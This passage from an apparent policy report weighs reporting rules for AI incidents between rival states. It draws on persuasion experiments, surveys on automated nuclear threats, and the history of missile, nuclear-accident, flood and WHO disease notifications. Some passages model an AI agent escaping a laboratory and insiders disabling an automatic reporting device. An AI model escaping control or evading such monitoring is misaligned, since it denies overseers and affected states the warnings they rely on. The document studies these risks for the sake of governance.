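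Most receivers behaved consistently, guessing red once the probability passed a personal threshold, but these thresholds varied widely. About a quarter of receivers had thresholds within five percentage points of the Bayesian one. The others included sceptics, who wanted more evidence than they needed, and gullible people, who wanted less. A rule that only just persuades a Bayesian is a poor choice for such a mixture. Given how receivers actually behaved, the best rule without proof would have scored 0.60 instead of 0.50. A sender unsure of its audience does better with fewer false alarms, as theory suggests for a state that doesn't know its rival's threshold for acting.

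Senders also chose more accurate rules when receivers needed stronger evidence. In a further treatment with 72 participants, guessing red paid only if the probability of red was at least 75 percent. The gap between a Bayesian's average belief after a red ball and after a blue one widened from 0.30 to 0.42, while theory predicted an increase from 0.25 to 0.63. So B would probably gain something by insisting on a low false alarm rate, but less than the models predict.

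A notice about a power grid would reach many organisations, each watching what the others do. Ziegler tested persuasion of several receivers at once and found public messages the most persuasive. Theory predicts this result when receivers prefer to act if others do too, as with utilities that might all disconnect on a rumour. When each receiver prefers to act if others do not, theory predicts that private messages will work better, but Ziegler found that they did no better than public ones.

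### What people read into silence

A state with no duty to report can still volunteer good news, so in theory B should treat a lack of proof of safety as a sign of danger. If incidents vary in severity, a state with a fairly mild one would rather reveal it than let B mistake it for a serious one. States with progressively worse incidents then have the same reason to disclose, until only the worst case stays hidden, a process economists call unravelling.

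In the laboratory, the process stops before all information is disclosed. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, had senders decide whether to disclose private information that they could not falsify. The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, so withholding was a sensible response.

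Benndorf, Kübler and Normann review a series of such experiments and also report that unravelling is generally incomplete, with some senders concealing their news even when it is not the worst.

In the opening example, 50 of the 1,000 nights of odd traffic are dangerous. Suppose A has no duty to report, but can and does send clean logs on all 950 harmless nights. A is then silent only on dangerous nights, so B should isolate the grid whenever it receives no logs. If B treats silence as no news, it keeps its prior estimate of a 5 percent chance of danger and leaves the grid connected on every dangerous night. The example is extreme, but it shows how a voluntary system can fail even when nobody lies and the evidence is perfect.

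Repeated feedback seems to correct receivers' lack of suspicion about silence. Jin and colleagues found that lack of suspicion where receivers did not get such feedback. Students in the urn experiment, who learned the ball's colour after each of 25 rounds, responded to a blank much as they did to an equally informative "red". Two governments dealing with rare incidents are closer to the receivers without repeated feedback. B may never learn what lay behind most of A's silences, and when it does, the officials who misread them may have left their posts.

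The standard theory leaves out this argument for a duty to report. Without such a duty, B would have to infer something unfavorable from every gap in reporting, and people are bad at that.

Senders who must tell the truth can still make it hard to understand. In another experiment, Jin, Luca and Martin required senders to report truthfully but let them choose how complex to make the report. Senders chose complex reports more than half the time, and most of this obfuscation benefited them because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading the reports. Receivers understood why someone would send a complex report but were overconfident about their ability to work it out.

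A could comply with the rule but still hide information in an incident notice, for example by sending 400 pages of network logs with the one relevant connection on page 312. A fixed form with a few required fields makes this harder, and it also stops the sender from choosing which aspects to mention. If the form has a field for foreign networks contacted, an empty field is at least easy to notice. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* studies senders who choose which of several attributes to reveal, so that the receiver has to draw conclusions from the selection as well as from the contents. If the receiver fails to do this, the sender has a reason to be selective.

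### Threats that a machine would carry out

A device that notifies B without asking anyone in A resembles Dead Hand, a partly automated nuclear system that the Soviet Union built during the Cold War. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it could not reach the leadership, it passed authority to launch to an officer in a bunker. The reasoning is that a threat backed by a machine should be easier to believe, because a leader might shrink from retaliating but a machine would not.

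Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested automated nuclear threats with three preregistered survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin first warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there, without mentioning nuclear weapons. He then threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO does so. Depending on the version, either humans keep control of the launch or Russia's AI systems would launch automatically on detecting a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft.

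Among 800 members of the public in September 2023, automating the threat raised the perceived chance that Russia would fire by just over 12 percentage points compared with human control. Twenty percent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 percent when it was human-controlled. But the description of the automated threat explicitly stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for a second sample of about 1,060 people in February 2024. The automated threat was still more credible, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

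In October 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz put the question to 117 members of the UK Parliament, the only politicians in the study, who read both versions in random order. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 39.1 percent with automation and 38.5 percent without it. That is no real difference, which suggests that automation adds almost nothing to a threat's credibility. But the MPs were about 9 percentage points less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine that nobody can bargain with, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down to voters. Neither explanation depends on the machine making the threat more believable.

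Stating the threat explicitly had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first sample, 35 percent of respondents thought nuclear use more likely than not after the vague warning, and 56 percent after an explicit threat of either kind. MPs moved in the same direction, but only by about four points. Schwartz and Horowitz also cite survey experiments by Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2023), in which Americans punished leaders for abandoning an explicit nuclear threat but not a vague one. If voters treat promises the same way, they would punish a leader more for ignoring a precise trigger than for deciding that an incident was not "serious", provided they found out.

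These results apply only in part to warnings, because the target of a threat wonders whether the sender would carry it out, while the receiver of a warning wonders whether the reported event happened. Automation can remove a leader's reluctance to act, but it doesn't make the sensors more accurate.

Deterrents and reporting devices also differ in what counts as success. A successful deterrent never goes off, so nobody learns how well it would have worked. A reporting device has to go off whenever its condition is met, and each false alarm makes it less credible. Fear of malfunction only hurts someone sending a warning, but it can help someone making a threat because the target may back down to be safe.

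That fear was substantial among the public. In the first sample, automation raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch by over 13 percentage points. Suppose B felt the same about an automatic notice, and raised its estimate of the false alarm rate in the grid example from 10 to 23 percent. Its posterior after a notice would drop from 32 to 17 percent, which is below the 20 percent at which it acts. B would ignore a machine whose honesty it did not doubt at all. (The MPs showed no significant increase in this fear, perhaps because they had more faith in testing before deployment.)

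The pledge to report, unlike the report itself, resembles a threat because it says what the sender will do in the future, and keeping it will hurt the sender. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) studies what players say and then do in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. Players kept 94 to 98 percent of their promises to cooperate but carried out only 50 percent of their threats to punish. All the threats came up in games between a person and an AI, and none in chats between two people. The high figure for promises is encouraging, but cooperating in such a game often serves the player who promised it. Reporting an escape from one's own laboratory may be closer to carrying out a punishment that also hurts the punisher.

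Pledging a penalty is another way to make such a commitment believable. Guerra, Lavie and Turrini (2025) ran an online experiment with 2,041 participants modelled on settling a lawsuit. One party knew how strong its case was, made a single settlement offer, and in some versions could bind itself to pay a penalty if it lost at trial. The pledges worked as a signal, in line with the theory. However, two rival states lack both the trial that settled who was right in this game and the experimenter who collected the money.

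### From volunteers to officials

Participants in all of these experiments were given information about the commitment that B would have to work out for itself. Fréchette and colleagues told receivers in the urn game the commitment probability. In the nuclear scenarios, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order and, in the automated versions of the first study, that the system is switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that uncertainty about whether the system is on could weaken an automated threat, but they leave the question to later research. The same uncertainty is the main problem for a reporting device in A's laboratory. The experiments therefore show how people act on a given level of trust, but very little about how a rival could earn it.

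The stakes are also small. A wrong guess about the ball means forgoing $2, and the students were paid $36.55 on average. Larger stakes might make people more careful or make leaders readier to break a rule, and an experiment with stakes this small can't show which. No one in the urn game has to answer to a security service that wants the message withheld. The experiment also studies individuals, whereas a government's reply to a warning results from an argument between people with different thresholds.

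Schwartz and Horowitz cite a meta-analysis by Kertzer (2022) that gives some support for using ordinary people as stand-ins for elites. Across 162 paired experiments on elites and the public, the effects had the same sign in over 98 percent of pairs and did not differ in size in almost 90 percent. But other studies have found relatively large gaps on nuclear questions, and in Schwartz and Horowitz's own study, automation made the threat more credible to the public but not to the MPs. AI incidents are technical and secret in much the same way as nuclear questions, so a survey of the public is a weak guide to how a national security council would treat an automatic notice.

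War games come closer to the real setting, because officials play them in groups. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a series by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) with military officers, government officials and academics from around the world. In a tense crisis, many players who could break into the other side's nuclear command system did so. A link that sends notices to B without human review would also be a tempting target, because anyone who broke into it could block a true alarm or send a false one.

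## The record of nuclear, missile and flood notification agreements

Washington and Moscow each already run a staffed Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which passes on the messages that the two countries' agreements require. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes how the American staff watch the line day and night, translate each message at once and test the connection every two hours.

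The history of this link, and of similar arrangements between other rivals, suggests which reporting rules states keep. Whether they keep a rule depends largely on who decides that an event must be reported and on what the other side can see for itself.

### Accidents in 1971, launches in 1988

In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union first promised to tell each other about nuclear accidents. The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, as published by the U.S. Department of State, requires each to immediately report an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation if it "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". Under the same condition, each must also report when its warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, a government may inform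 the other when "in its view" the interest of averting war justifies it.

The state that has the accident therefore also decides, during an emergency, whether the accident matters. In September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported five missile launches from the United States. Gottemoeller and Zhukov recount that a colonel, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert. The Soviet Union kept the episode secret for years. The 1971 agreement could be read as requiring it to notify Washington immediately, because the false alarm came at one of the tensest times of the Cold War. But it could also be read as requiring no notice, since Petrov had judged the alarm false and the risk of war had passed.

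Podvig (2025) finds that accidents happened in the Soviet nuclear arsenal. But outsiders can't tell which accidents "could create a risk" of war, so they can't work out how many notices Moscow should have sent. This makes it very hard to catch a state breaking a promise to give notice of such accidents.

The 1988 agreement requires much less judgment. The U.S. Department of State's text of the *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of "any launch" of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, with the planned date, the launch area and the impact area. A government knows whether it is about to launch a missile, and the other government's satellites and radars will soon detect the launch even if no notice came.

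The agreement also doesn't require navies to disclose a submarine's exact position, which is what they most want to hide. The sender of a submarine launch notice need only name a sea, a bay or a quarter of an ocean, and can decide how large an impact area to declare.

The agreement leaves one gap, because a notice stays valid for four days and a state that cancels the launch doesn't have to say so. A state could therefore cover every day of the year with 92 notices, and the other side would learn little from them about whether to expect a launch on any particular day. The other side could easily detect this by counting the announced launches that didn't take place.

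The sender of a launch notice mainly wants the receiver to believe it. If A tests a missile, neither A nor B wants B to mistake the test for an attack. Because their interests align, this is close to the case in which, according to the theory, a binding promise adds least. A gets no such benefit from giving notice that an AI agent has escaped from A's own laboratory.

Reputation also works far better for launches than for rare accidents. Suppose a state launches ten missiles a year and discounts the future by 10 percent a year. Its discount factor from one launch to the next is about 0.99. The formula from the concealment example implies that this would keep the state honest even if its rival caught only one breach in fifty. In practice, the rival sees nearly every launch.

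A notice still has to reach the people who would act on it. In 1995 Norwegian scientists told Russia's foreign ministry that they would launch a research rocket, but for reasons still unknown, the message never reached the defence ministry. Russia's early-warning crews detected the rocket, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their "nuclear briefcases". Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that a notice sent through the Russian center would have prevented the scare. An AI notice sent to B's foreign ministry could just as easily fail to reach the engineers who run B's grid.

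The link has also been useful for messages that no rule required. On September 11, 2001, when the Pentagon's own line to the Russian military was down, the deputy secretary of state used the center to tell Moscow that American forces had gone on high alert and that the alert was not directed at Russia. Years of compulsory messages had kept the channel in working order.

### Launch notices after New START

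Gottemoeller and Zhukov count more than 25,000 notices sent under New START, a treaty signed in 2010 that limited American and Russian strategic weapons. Russia stopped carrying out the treaty in February 2023. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that it expired on 5 February 2026 and that the United States had not responded to Russia's offer to keep observing its limits. The older promise to announce launches appears to have survived both events.

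*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a UK government-funded study of launch notices, collects most of the evidence. Russia's foreign ministry said in October 2023 that Russia was still sending launch notices. The State Department wrote in April 2025 that the 1988 agreement remained in force independently of New START. Neither side has accused the other of a breach since New START expired, and Alberque and colleagues infer from this that both still comply.

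Later events support that inference. On 12 May 2026 Russia tested Sarmat, a new intercontinental missile, and the Kremlin said it had notified the United States, according to AFP's *Russia tests long-range missile after US nuclear treaty expires* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated in November, notes that Russian officials have restated their commitment to launch notification.

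Much of this rests on Russia's own statements. But the United States would have known if a notice was missing, and it had no obvious reason to keep quiet about it. In the summer of 2026, it was publicly complaining about the notice it had received from China.

Russia also notified the United States in November 2024 before it fired an Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Oreshnik is an intermediate-range missile, so the 1988 agreement did not clearly require the notice. The notice preceded a real attack and went to a government that was arming the target, so it is harder to dismiss than a notice of a routine test. Russia still had a strong motive to give it, since American officers might otherwise have mistaken the launch for the start of a nuclear strike.

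Russia stopped sending the notices required by New START but kept announcing missile launches, although both sets of notices used the same channel between the same governments. The New START notices were part of a bargain about the size of each arsenal, and Russia could stop sending them to show its displeasure with American policy. If it stopped announcing launches, it would expose itself to a dangerous misunderstanding.

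Having technicians handle routine notices may also help, because leaders who never see a notice have few chances to override the rule. Alberque and colleagues similarly think the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea has been partly shielded from politics because the American and Soviet navies negotiated it and carried it out themselves. The navies have held their annual review in every year but 1994, 2004 and 2014. A notice about an escaped AI agent would go straight to leaders, so it would lack this protection.

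The United States and Russia have had much less success with more ambitious schemes. In 2000 they agreed to set up a joint center in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would work together and share data from their countries' early-warning systems. A companion agreement would have extended launch notices to many shorter-range missiles and to space rockets, with a second notice after each launch. Neither scheme went into operation. The governments argued about funding, liability and taxes, and Russia refused to go ahead while the United States was building missile defenses with its NATO allies.

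### The same launch without a rule

China launches the same kinds of missile but has no launch agreement with the United States. It gave Washington notice of an intercontinental missile test over the Pacific in 2024. On 6 July 2026 it tested a submarine-launched missile over the same ocean. This time, the State Department complained that the notice came only a few hours ahead and gave too few details, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026).

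In August 2026, 41 governments called on every state that launches ballistic missiles to give at least 24 hours' notice (Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, 2026). China's ambassador rejected the call as political, saying that China had given some notices voluntarily and ad hoc but was not bound by that practice. Lenta.ru's *Стала известна реакция России на предложение США сообщать о запусках ракет* (2026) reports that Russia's foreign ministry called the proposal unrealistic and muddled, but added that it was not aimed at Russia, which already had bilateral arrangements for exchanging notices.

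This is about as close as the record comes to comparing a rule with discretion for the same type of event and the same receiver. Under the rule, a government still appears to give its notices while at war with a country that the United States was arming. China had no such rule, and the quality of its notice changed from one test to the next. The American analysts who watched the July launch had no way to interpret a late or missing notice, because China had never said when it would send one.

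Two countries are too few to show that the rule made the difference. China's choice of partners suggests that the states that sign a rule may be the ones that would have sent decent notices anyway. China signed a launch notification agreement with Russia in 2009, so it doesn't object to such rules in general, but with the United States it cites worries about operational security and intelligence gathering.

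The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary 2002 code on ballistic missiles, falls between a binding rule and discretion. Its 145 members pledge to give notice of missile and space rocket launches, but the code sets no clear deadline and does not firmly define which missiles count. Russia began sending notices in 2004 but stopped in 2008, complaining among other things that the United States was not complying. This use of reciprocity as a penalty initially reduced the number of notices. In 2010 the United States began sending its own to encourage Russia to resume. Members keep their notices confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how well either country has complied since.

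### Nuclear accidents that cross borders

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government had full discretion over what to tell other countries. It made no public announcement for almost three days. By then, workers at a Swedish nuclear power station had found the fallout.

Five months later, governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties. A state must give notice of an accident if radioactive material escapes or is likely to, and the release both has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

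This trigger has one clear advantage over definitions of an AI incident that require actual harm, because the words "likely", "may" and "could" mean that a state owes a warning before anyone abroad has suffered. But the same words require the state where the accident happened to make a series of forecasts. That state has the best data and the strongest reason to be optimistic. Its neighbours can measure material that drifts over the border, usually some days later, but those measurements cannot show what the operators knew at the time.

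In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission. French specialists used weather data to place the source somewhere between the Volga and the Urals. Russia, which has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel in the southern Urals, denied that any accident had happened there and sent no notice.

The amounts that reached the rest of Europe were too small to threaten anyone's health. A government that knew all about the release could therefore have argued that the release had no "radiological safety significance" for another state and did not require notification. From outside, Russia's silence was consistent with no accident, an accident below the threshold, or concealment, and the convention, which had been in force for three decades, did not help Russia's neighbours determine which had occurred.

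The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident gives states more discretion over weapons accidents than over civilian ones. Its duty to notify covers reactors "wherever located", fuel plants, waste stores, transport and a few other uses of radioactive material. Under a separate article, states may give notice of other nuclear accidents, including those involving weapons, but are not required to.

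On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed several people and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. Russian officials said the test had involved an isotope power source. American officials later said that Russia had been recovering a nuclear-powered missile. If they were right, the missile contained a reactor, which the convention covers, but Russia could still say that no significant release had crossed a border. The facts needed to decide whether Russia owed a notice were again military secrets.

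Within days of the explosion, several Russian radiation monitoring stations stopped sending data to the organization that prepares for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The stations belong to a worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests. Their operators blamed communication problems. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary. His claim had some basis, because the treaty has never come into force.

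This is the closest precedent for someone in A unplugging a reporting device. The stations normally send data continuously, so people noticed the gap, and it drew more attention to the accident. If a device sends a message only when something goes wrong, its silence looks the same whether it is working or unplugged. The American and Russian centers avoid this problem with tests every two hours. A reporting device in an AI laboratory could likewise send a signal every hour, so that switching it off would alert B. B would not learn what had happened, and might have to tolerate some gaps caused by network faults.

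### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have followed one reporting rule through repeated crises. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities and to exchange lists of the facilities' locations every year. They first exchanged lists in 1992 and have continued since, according to Alberque and colleagues.

The two governments exchange these lists on a fixed date, so neither has to judge whether a disclosure is due, and each sees at once whether the other's list has arrived. Neither can tell as easily whether the list is complete, though each has some reason to be honest about its main sites because the agreement protects the places listed. The exchanges show that bitter rivals can maintain a routine for decades. They provide little evidence of whether either government would report a disaster, since a fixed-date exchange never requires them to send bad news.

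The two countries added a rule for missile tests in 2005. Each must give at least 72 hours' notice before a five-day window in which it plans to test a surface-to-surface ballistic missile. Tested missiles must also stay at least 40 kilometres from the border and land at least 75 kilometres from it. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles or most launches from submarines.

The agreement between India and Pakistan to notify each other of missile tests remains in operation, but its record is patchier than that of the American-Russian agreement. Officials in New Delhi and Islamabad told Alberque and colleagues that the other side had failed to announce some launches it should have. Each side has an interest in blaming the other, and nobody has published a count, so it is hard to say how often this happens. The agreement also permits several launches in one window, so either side could fear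 that one of the announced tests will turn out to be an attack.

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, where it flew more than 100 kilometres before crashing. India had emergency hotlines to Pakistan but did not use them to warn it of the missile. It acknowledged the launch 48 hours later. Some Pakistani leaders still believe the launch was deliberate.

India did not break the 2005 agreement, which excludes cruise missiles. Including them would have made no difference, because a state can't give 72 hours' notice of an accident. India and Pakistan signed a separate agreement on accidents in 2007, but it concerns nuclear weapons, and the BrahMos was unarmed.

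This is a discouraging precedent for the grid case. A dangerous machine left its owner's control and entered the territory of a nuclear-armed rival. The owner had strong reason to explain quickly, since Pakistan might have taken the missile for an attack. It also had working telephone lines and many years' practice at exchanging notices. But no rule covered this kind of event, and officials who were free to decide whether to call Pakistan evidently chose not to. Some mixture of confusion and embarrassment held them back despite the risk of war.

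### Flood warnings outside the treaty

An upstream state has little reason to be ashamed of a flood unless it has mismanaged a dam, and a timely warning saves lives with almost no burden on the sender. India controls the upper reaches of several rivers that flow into Pakistan. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 divides those rivers between the two countries and requires each to tell the other, as far ahead as practicable, about unusual reservoir releases and about floods that may affect it.

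India announced in April 2025 that it was holding the Indus Waters Treaty in abeyance, after an attack on tourists in Kashmir. When heavy monsoon rains came that August, India reportedly still warned Pakistan of floods, but through its diplomats in Islamabad instead of the commission the treaty created. It described the warnings as a humanitarian gesture.

Pakistan got warnings both with and without the treaty, which suggests that the treaty was not the only reason India sent them. But Pakistan can no longer rely on silence, because India can stop sending voluntary warnings at any time without breaking a promise. When no warning comes, officials downstream have to decide for themselves whether the water is low or India has chosen not to warn them.

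### Rules that were easy to keep

The table compares the six bilateral and multilateral rules that say most about triggers.

| Rule | What triggers a notice | Who judges | What the other side can see | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet accidents, 1971 | An incident that "could create a risk" of nuclear war | The state that had the incident | Often nothing | Outsiders cannot tell |
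| US–Soviet launches, 1988 | Any planned strategic missile launch | No judgment needed | The launch | Notices apparently continued through 2026 |
| Nuclear accidents, 1986 | A release that "could be" significant abroad | The state that had the accident | Fallout, some days later | No notice of the 2017 ruthenium release |
| India–Pakistan facility lists, 1988 | A yearly date | No judgment needed | Whether a list arrives | Exchanged every year since 1992 |
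| India–Pakistan missile tests, 2005 | A planned ballistic missile test | Little judgment needed | Usually the launch | In operation, with complaints of gaps |
| Indus floods, 1960 | A flood that may affect the other state | The upstream state | The water, when it arrives | Warnings in 2025, but outside the treaty |

Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements on launch notices have lasted, while broad and intrusive schemes often fail. The table fits that conclusion, but every clear trigger in it is a calendar date or an event that a state plans in advance, and every vague one concerns accidents or floods. The notices with clear triggers may have kept coming because of the wording or because they were less painful to send. These six cases can't separate the two explanations, so they don't show that a sufficiently clear trigger would make an AI rule last as well.

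States also choose which rules to sign, and may sign only those they expect to keep easily. If so, high compliance would show that they predict their own behaviour well, but would be little evidence of how they would behave under a harder rule.

Suppose that diplomats propose 100 easy rules, which states would follow 95 percent of the time, and 100 awkward ones, which they would follow 40 percent of the time. States sign 90 of the easy rules and 10 of the awkward ones. Anyone who studied the 100 signed rules would find that states followed them 89.5 percent of the time. If B used that figure as its commitment probability for a new and awkward AI rule, it would believe A's alarms in the precautions example, which need 0.75, and relax at A's silence in the concealment example, which needs 0.42. The true figure of 0.40 is too low for either. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured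 the real ones.)

The drafting history suggests that this sort of selection happens. The governments that wrote the 1986 convention made notice optional for weapons accidents, the ones a military would most like to hide. India and Pakistan left most submarine launches out of their agreement. A group of US senators had wanted the American and Soviet centers to manage crises and discuss nuclear doctrine, but the two governments settled for a communications line that carries notices required by other agreements. The two sides agreed on the 1988 launch rule with little difficulty, however. They took it from the unfinished strategic arms talks in mid-May and signed it by the end of the month.

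A rule gives better evidence if it becomes harder to follow after states have signed it, because they could not have chosen it with that difficulty in mind. The 1988 rule meets this condition only in part. Relations between Washington and Moscow are far worse than its drafters could have hoped, and the notices seem to have continued. But hostility has not made launch notices much harder to send, and if anything it has made a misunderstanding more dangerous for both sides. The 1986 convention was harder to follow in 2017, assuming that Russia knew about the ruthenium release, because an honest notice would have embarrassed its nuclear industry, but Russia could keep silent without clearly breaking the convention.

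None of these agreements has a fixed trigger that requires the sender to report bad news it could hope to hide. An AI disclosure rule for escaped agents would need one, so the record of launch notices doesn't by itself show how well such a rule would work. A and B might well sign a rule about planned tests of powerful AI systems and follow it punctually for twenty years. B would then have good evidence that A announces its tests, but little evidence about what A would do if an agent escaped.

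## Fixed lists and judgment in disease outbreak reporting

The International Health Regulations, on which Gomez and colleagues modelled their AI list, contain a fixed trigger for reporting disease outbreaks. A government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of certain diseases, even when the news is embarrassing. The Regulations also contain a second trigger that depends on judgment, and the same officials apply both.

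Until 2007, the International Health Regulations required governments to report only three listed diseases, cholera, plague and yellow fever. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) was new, so it was not on the list when it appeared in southern China. McAlarnen, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*, recount that China's health ministry reported 300 cases to WHO on 11 February 2003 and later acknowledged that the outbreak went back to 16 November 2002. SARS eventually reached 29 countries. Governments rewrote the Regulations in 2005, and the new version took effect in June 2007.

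### Two triggers in one annex

Annex 2 of the 2005 Regulations names four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, and SARS. Rodier, Greenspan and colleagues (2007) explain in *Global Public Health Security* that a state must report even one case of any of these immediately, regardless of the context.

For other events, including chemical and radioactive releases, officials answer four questions:

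1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two of the four questions is yes, the state must notify WHO. It must therefore report an event that is serious and unusual even if the event is unlikely to cross a border. WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* also has a middle group of diseases, which includes cholera and Ebola. Officials must always apply the four questions to events involving these diseases, but they have to notify WHO only if at least two answers are yes.

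A laboratory test can usually settle whether a patient has a listed disease such as smallpox. The influenza entry even covers viruses that nobody has seen before, because a laboratory can tell that a subtype is new. It would be hard to make the entries on an AI list as easy to check. No such test exists for "loss of control", for example, which is one of the entries that Gomez and colleagues propose. Apart from influenza, though, the disease list covers only the diseases it names. It includes SARS but did not cover COVID-19, which is caused by a closely related virus, and governments still disagree about whether China's first warnings met the Regulations' requirements.

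A state must send a notice within 24 hours of assessing an event. Under a separate annex, states should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, but an official who wants more time can always say that the assessment isn't finished.

Officials have some discretion even with the fixed list, though its rule for smallpox is about as automatic as international law gets. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the office responsible asks the health department for approval before it reports a listed disease, and it has 24 hours from confirmation of the case. If officials only suspect the disease, they may discuss it with WHO but don't have to.

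### When the government is not the only source

WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) let the agency act on reports from other sources, such as newspapers or doctors, when a government keeps quiet about an outbreak. WHO must first ask the government to verify the report, and the government has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply. If it then refuses to cooperate and the risk is large enough, WHO may tell other states what it knows.

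According to WHO's *IHR Brief 2*, a state must also inform WHO within 24 hours if it finds evidence of a health risk abroad, such as an infected traveller arriving at its airport. A state that isn't sure whether it must report an event can consult WHO in confidence.

None of the bilateral agreements on missiles or nuclear accidents gives an outside body this power. In the grid case, a cloud provider or a third country that noticed the escaped agent could go to an international office, which would then ask A about it. How well this works depends on how much outsiders can see, and they may see less of an escaped agent than of an outbreak. Sick people turn up in hospitals and cross borders, but an agent's traffic may look like anybody else's.

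### Whether officials agree

If honest officials disagree about whether a notice is due, B learns little from a notice and even less from its absence. In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011) tested whether officials agree by sending ten invented events to 193 national focal points, the offices that handle each country's notices. Between November 2009 and January 2010, 142 replied. Each respondent answered the four questions for every event and then decided whether it required notification. Seven public health experts did the same, and the researchers used an answer as the standard if at least five of the experts gave it.

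Most focal points considered each of six of the ten events notifiable, with a median of 80 percent agreeing. On the other four, the median share giving the more popular answer was 55 percent. Two officials picked at random would therefore disagree about a third of the time on a typical event among the first six, and about half the time on a typical event among the other four.

The officials agreed on cases that common sense could settle. Few disputed that heavy arsenic contamination of drinking water is serious, or that a SARS-like pneumonia that kills health workers is unusual. They disagreed about whether a moderate rise in dengue was serious, and whether a local outbreak of bacteria that resisted every antibiotic was unexpected. One could argue that it was expected, since antibiotic resistance had been growing for years. Even when most officials agreed, they were not necessarily right.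 Seventy-eight percent of focal points would have reported an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people, while the experts couldn't agree on an answer.

One of the events was a case of wild polio, which a state must always report. Between 76 and 91 percent of the officials said it had to be reported. At least 9 percent failed to apply the fixed list correctly, even in a survey, where they faced no political pressure and no trade was at stake. Some of them may have been confused because they had to answer the four questions for polio too.

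Judged by their own answers to the four questions, 64 percent of focal points also broke the rule for combining answers at least once, and this affected 15 percent of all decisions. On average, officials found that 71 percent of the unlisted events met two or more criteria but considered only 66 percent notifiable, or 62 percent going by personal opinion alone. The rule therefore seems to have led them to send more notices than they would have chosen to.

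Following it strictly would have produced more false alarms. The experts thought four of the events did not need to be reported, and the typical focal point correctly left out two of them. If officials had always followed their own answers, the typical focal point would have left out only one.

*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested strict use of the two-of-four rule on a much larger set of real events. An investigator applied the rule mechanically to 175 past outbreaks of emerging diseases, using only the information available at the time. Three experts then judged with hindsight that 46 of the outbreaks had been of international concern. The rule would have required notices for 44 of these, but also for 80 of the other 129.

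In the grid example from the opening, a trigger with these error rates would send a notice on 96 percent of the dangerous nights and 62 percent of the harmless ones. A notice would raise B's estimate of danger from 5 percent to about 7.5 percent, far below the 20 percent at which B acts. The notice would be barely more informative than a warning from the sender who warned freely to make B act, even though A would be entirely honest here. Silence would be more informative, since it would lower B's estimate to 0.6 percent.

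The comparison is somewhat unfair to Annex 2. Officials normally screen out trivial events before applying the four questions, and Edelstein and colleagues' investigator did not. A notice to WHO also starts a confidential conversation, so a false alarm wastes little more than some staff time. Haustein and colleagues and Edelstein and colleagues both consider over-reporting tolerable as long as there are few notices. False alarms would be less tolerable to a rival that had to decide urgently whether to disconnect a power grid.

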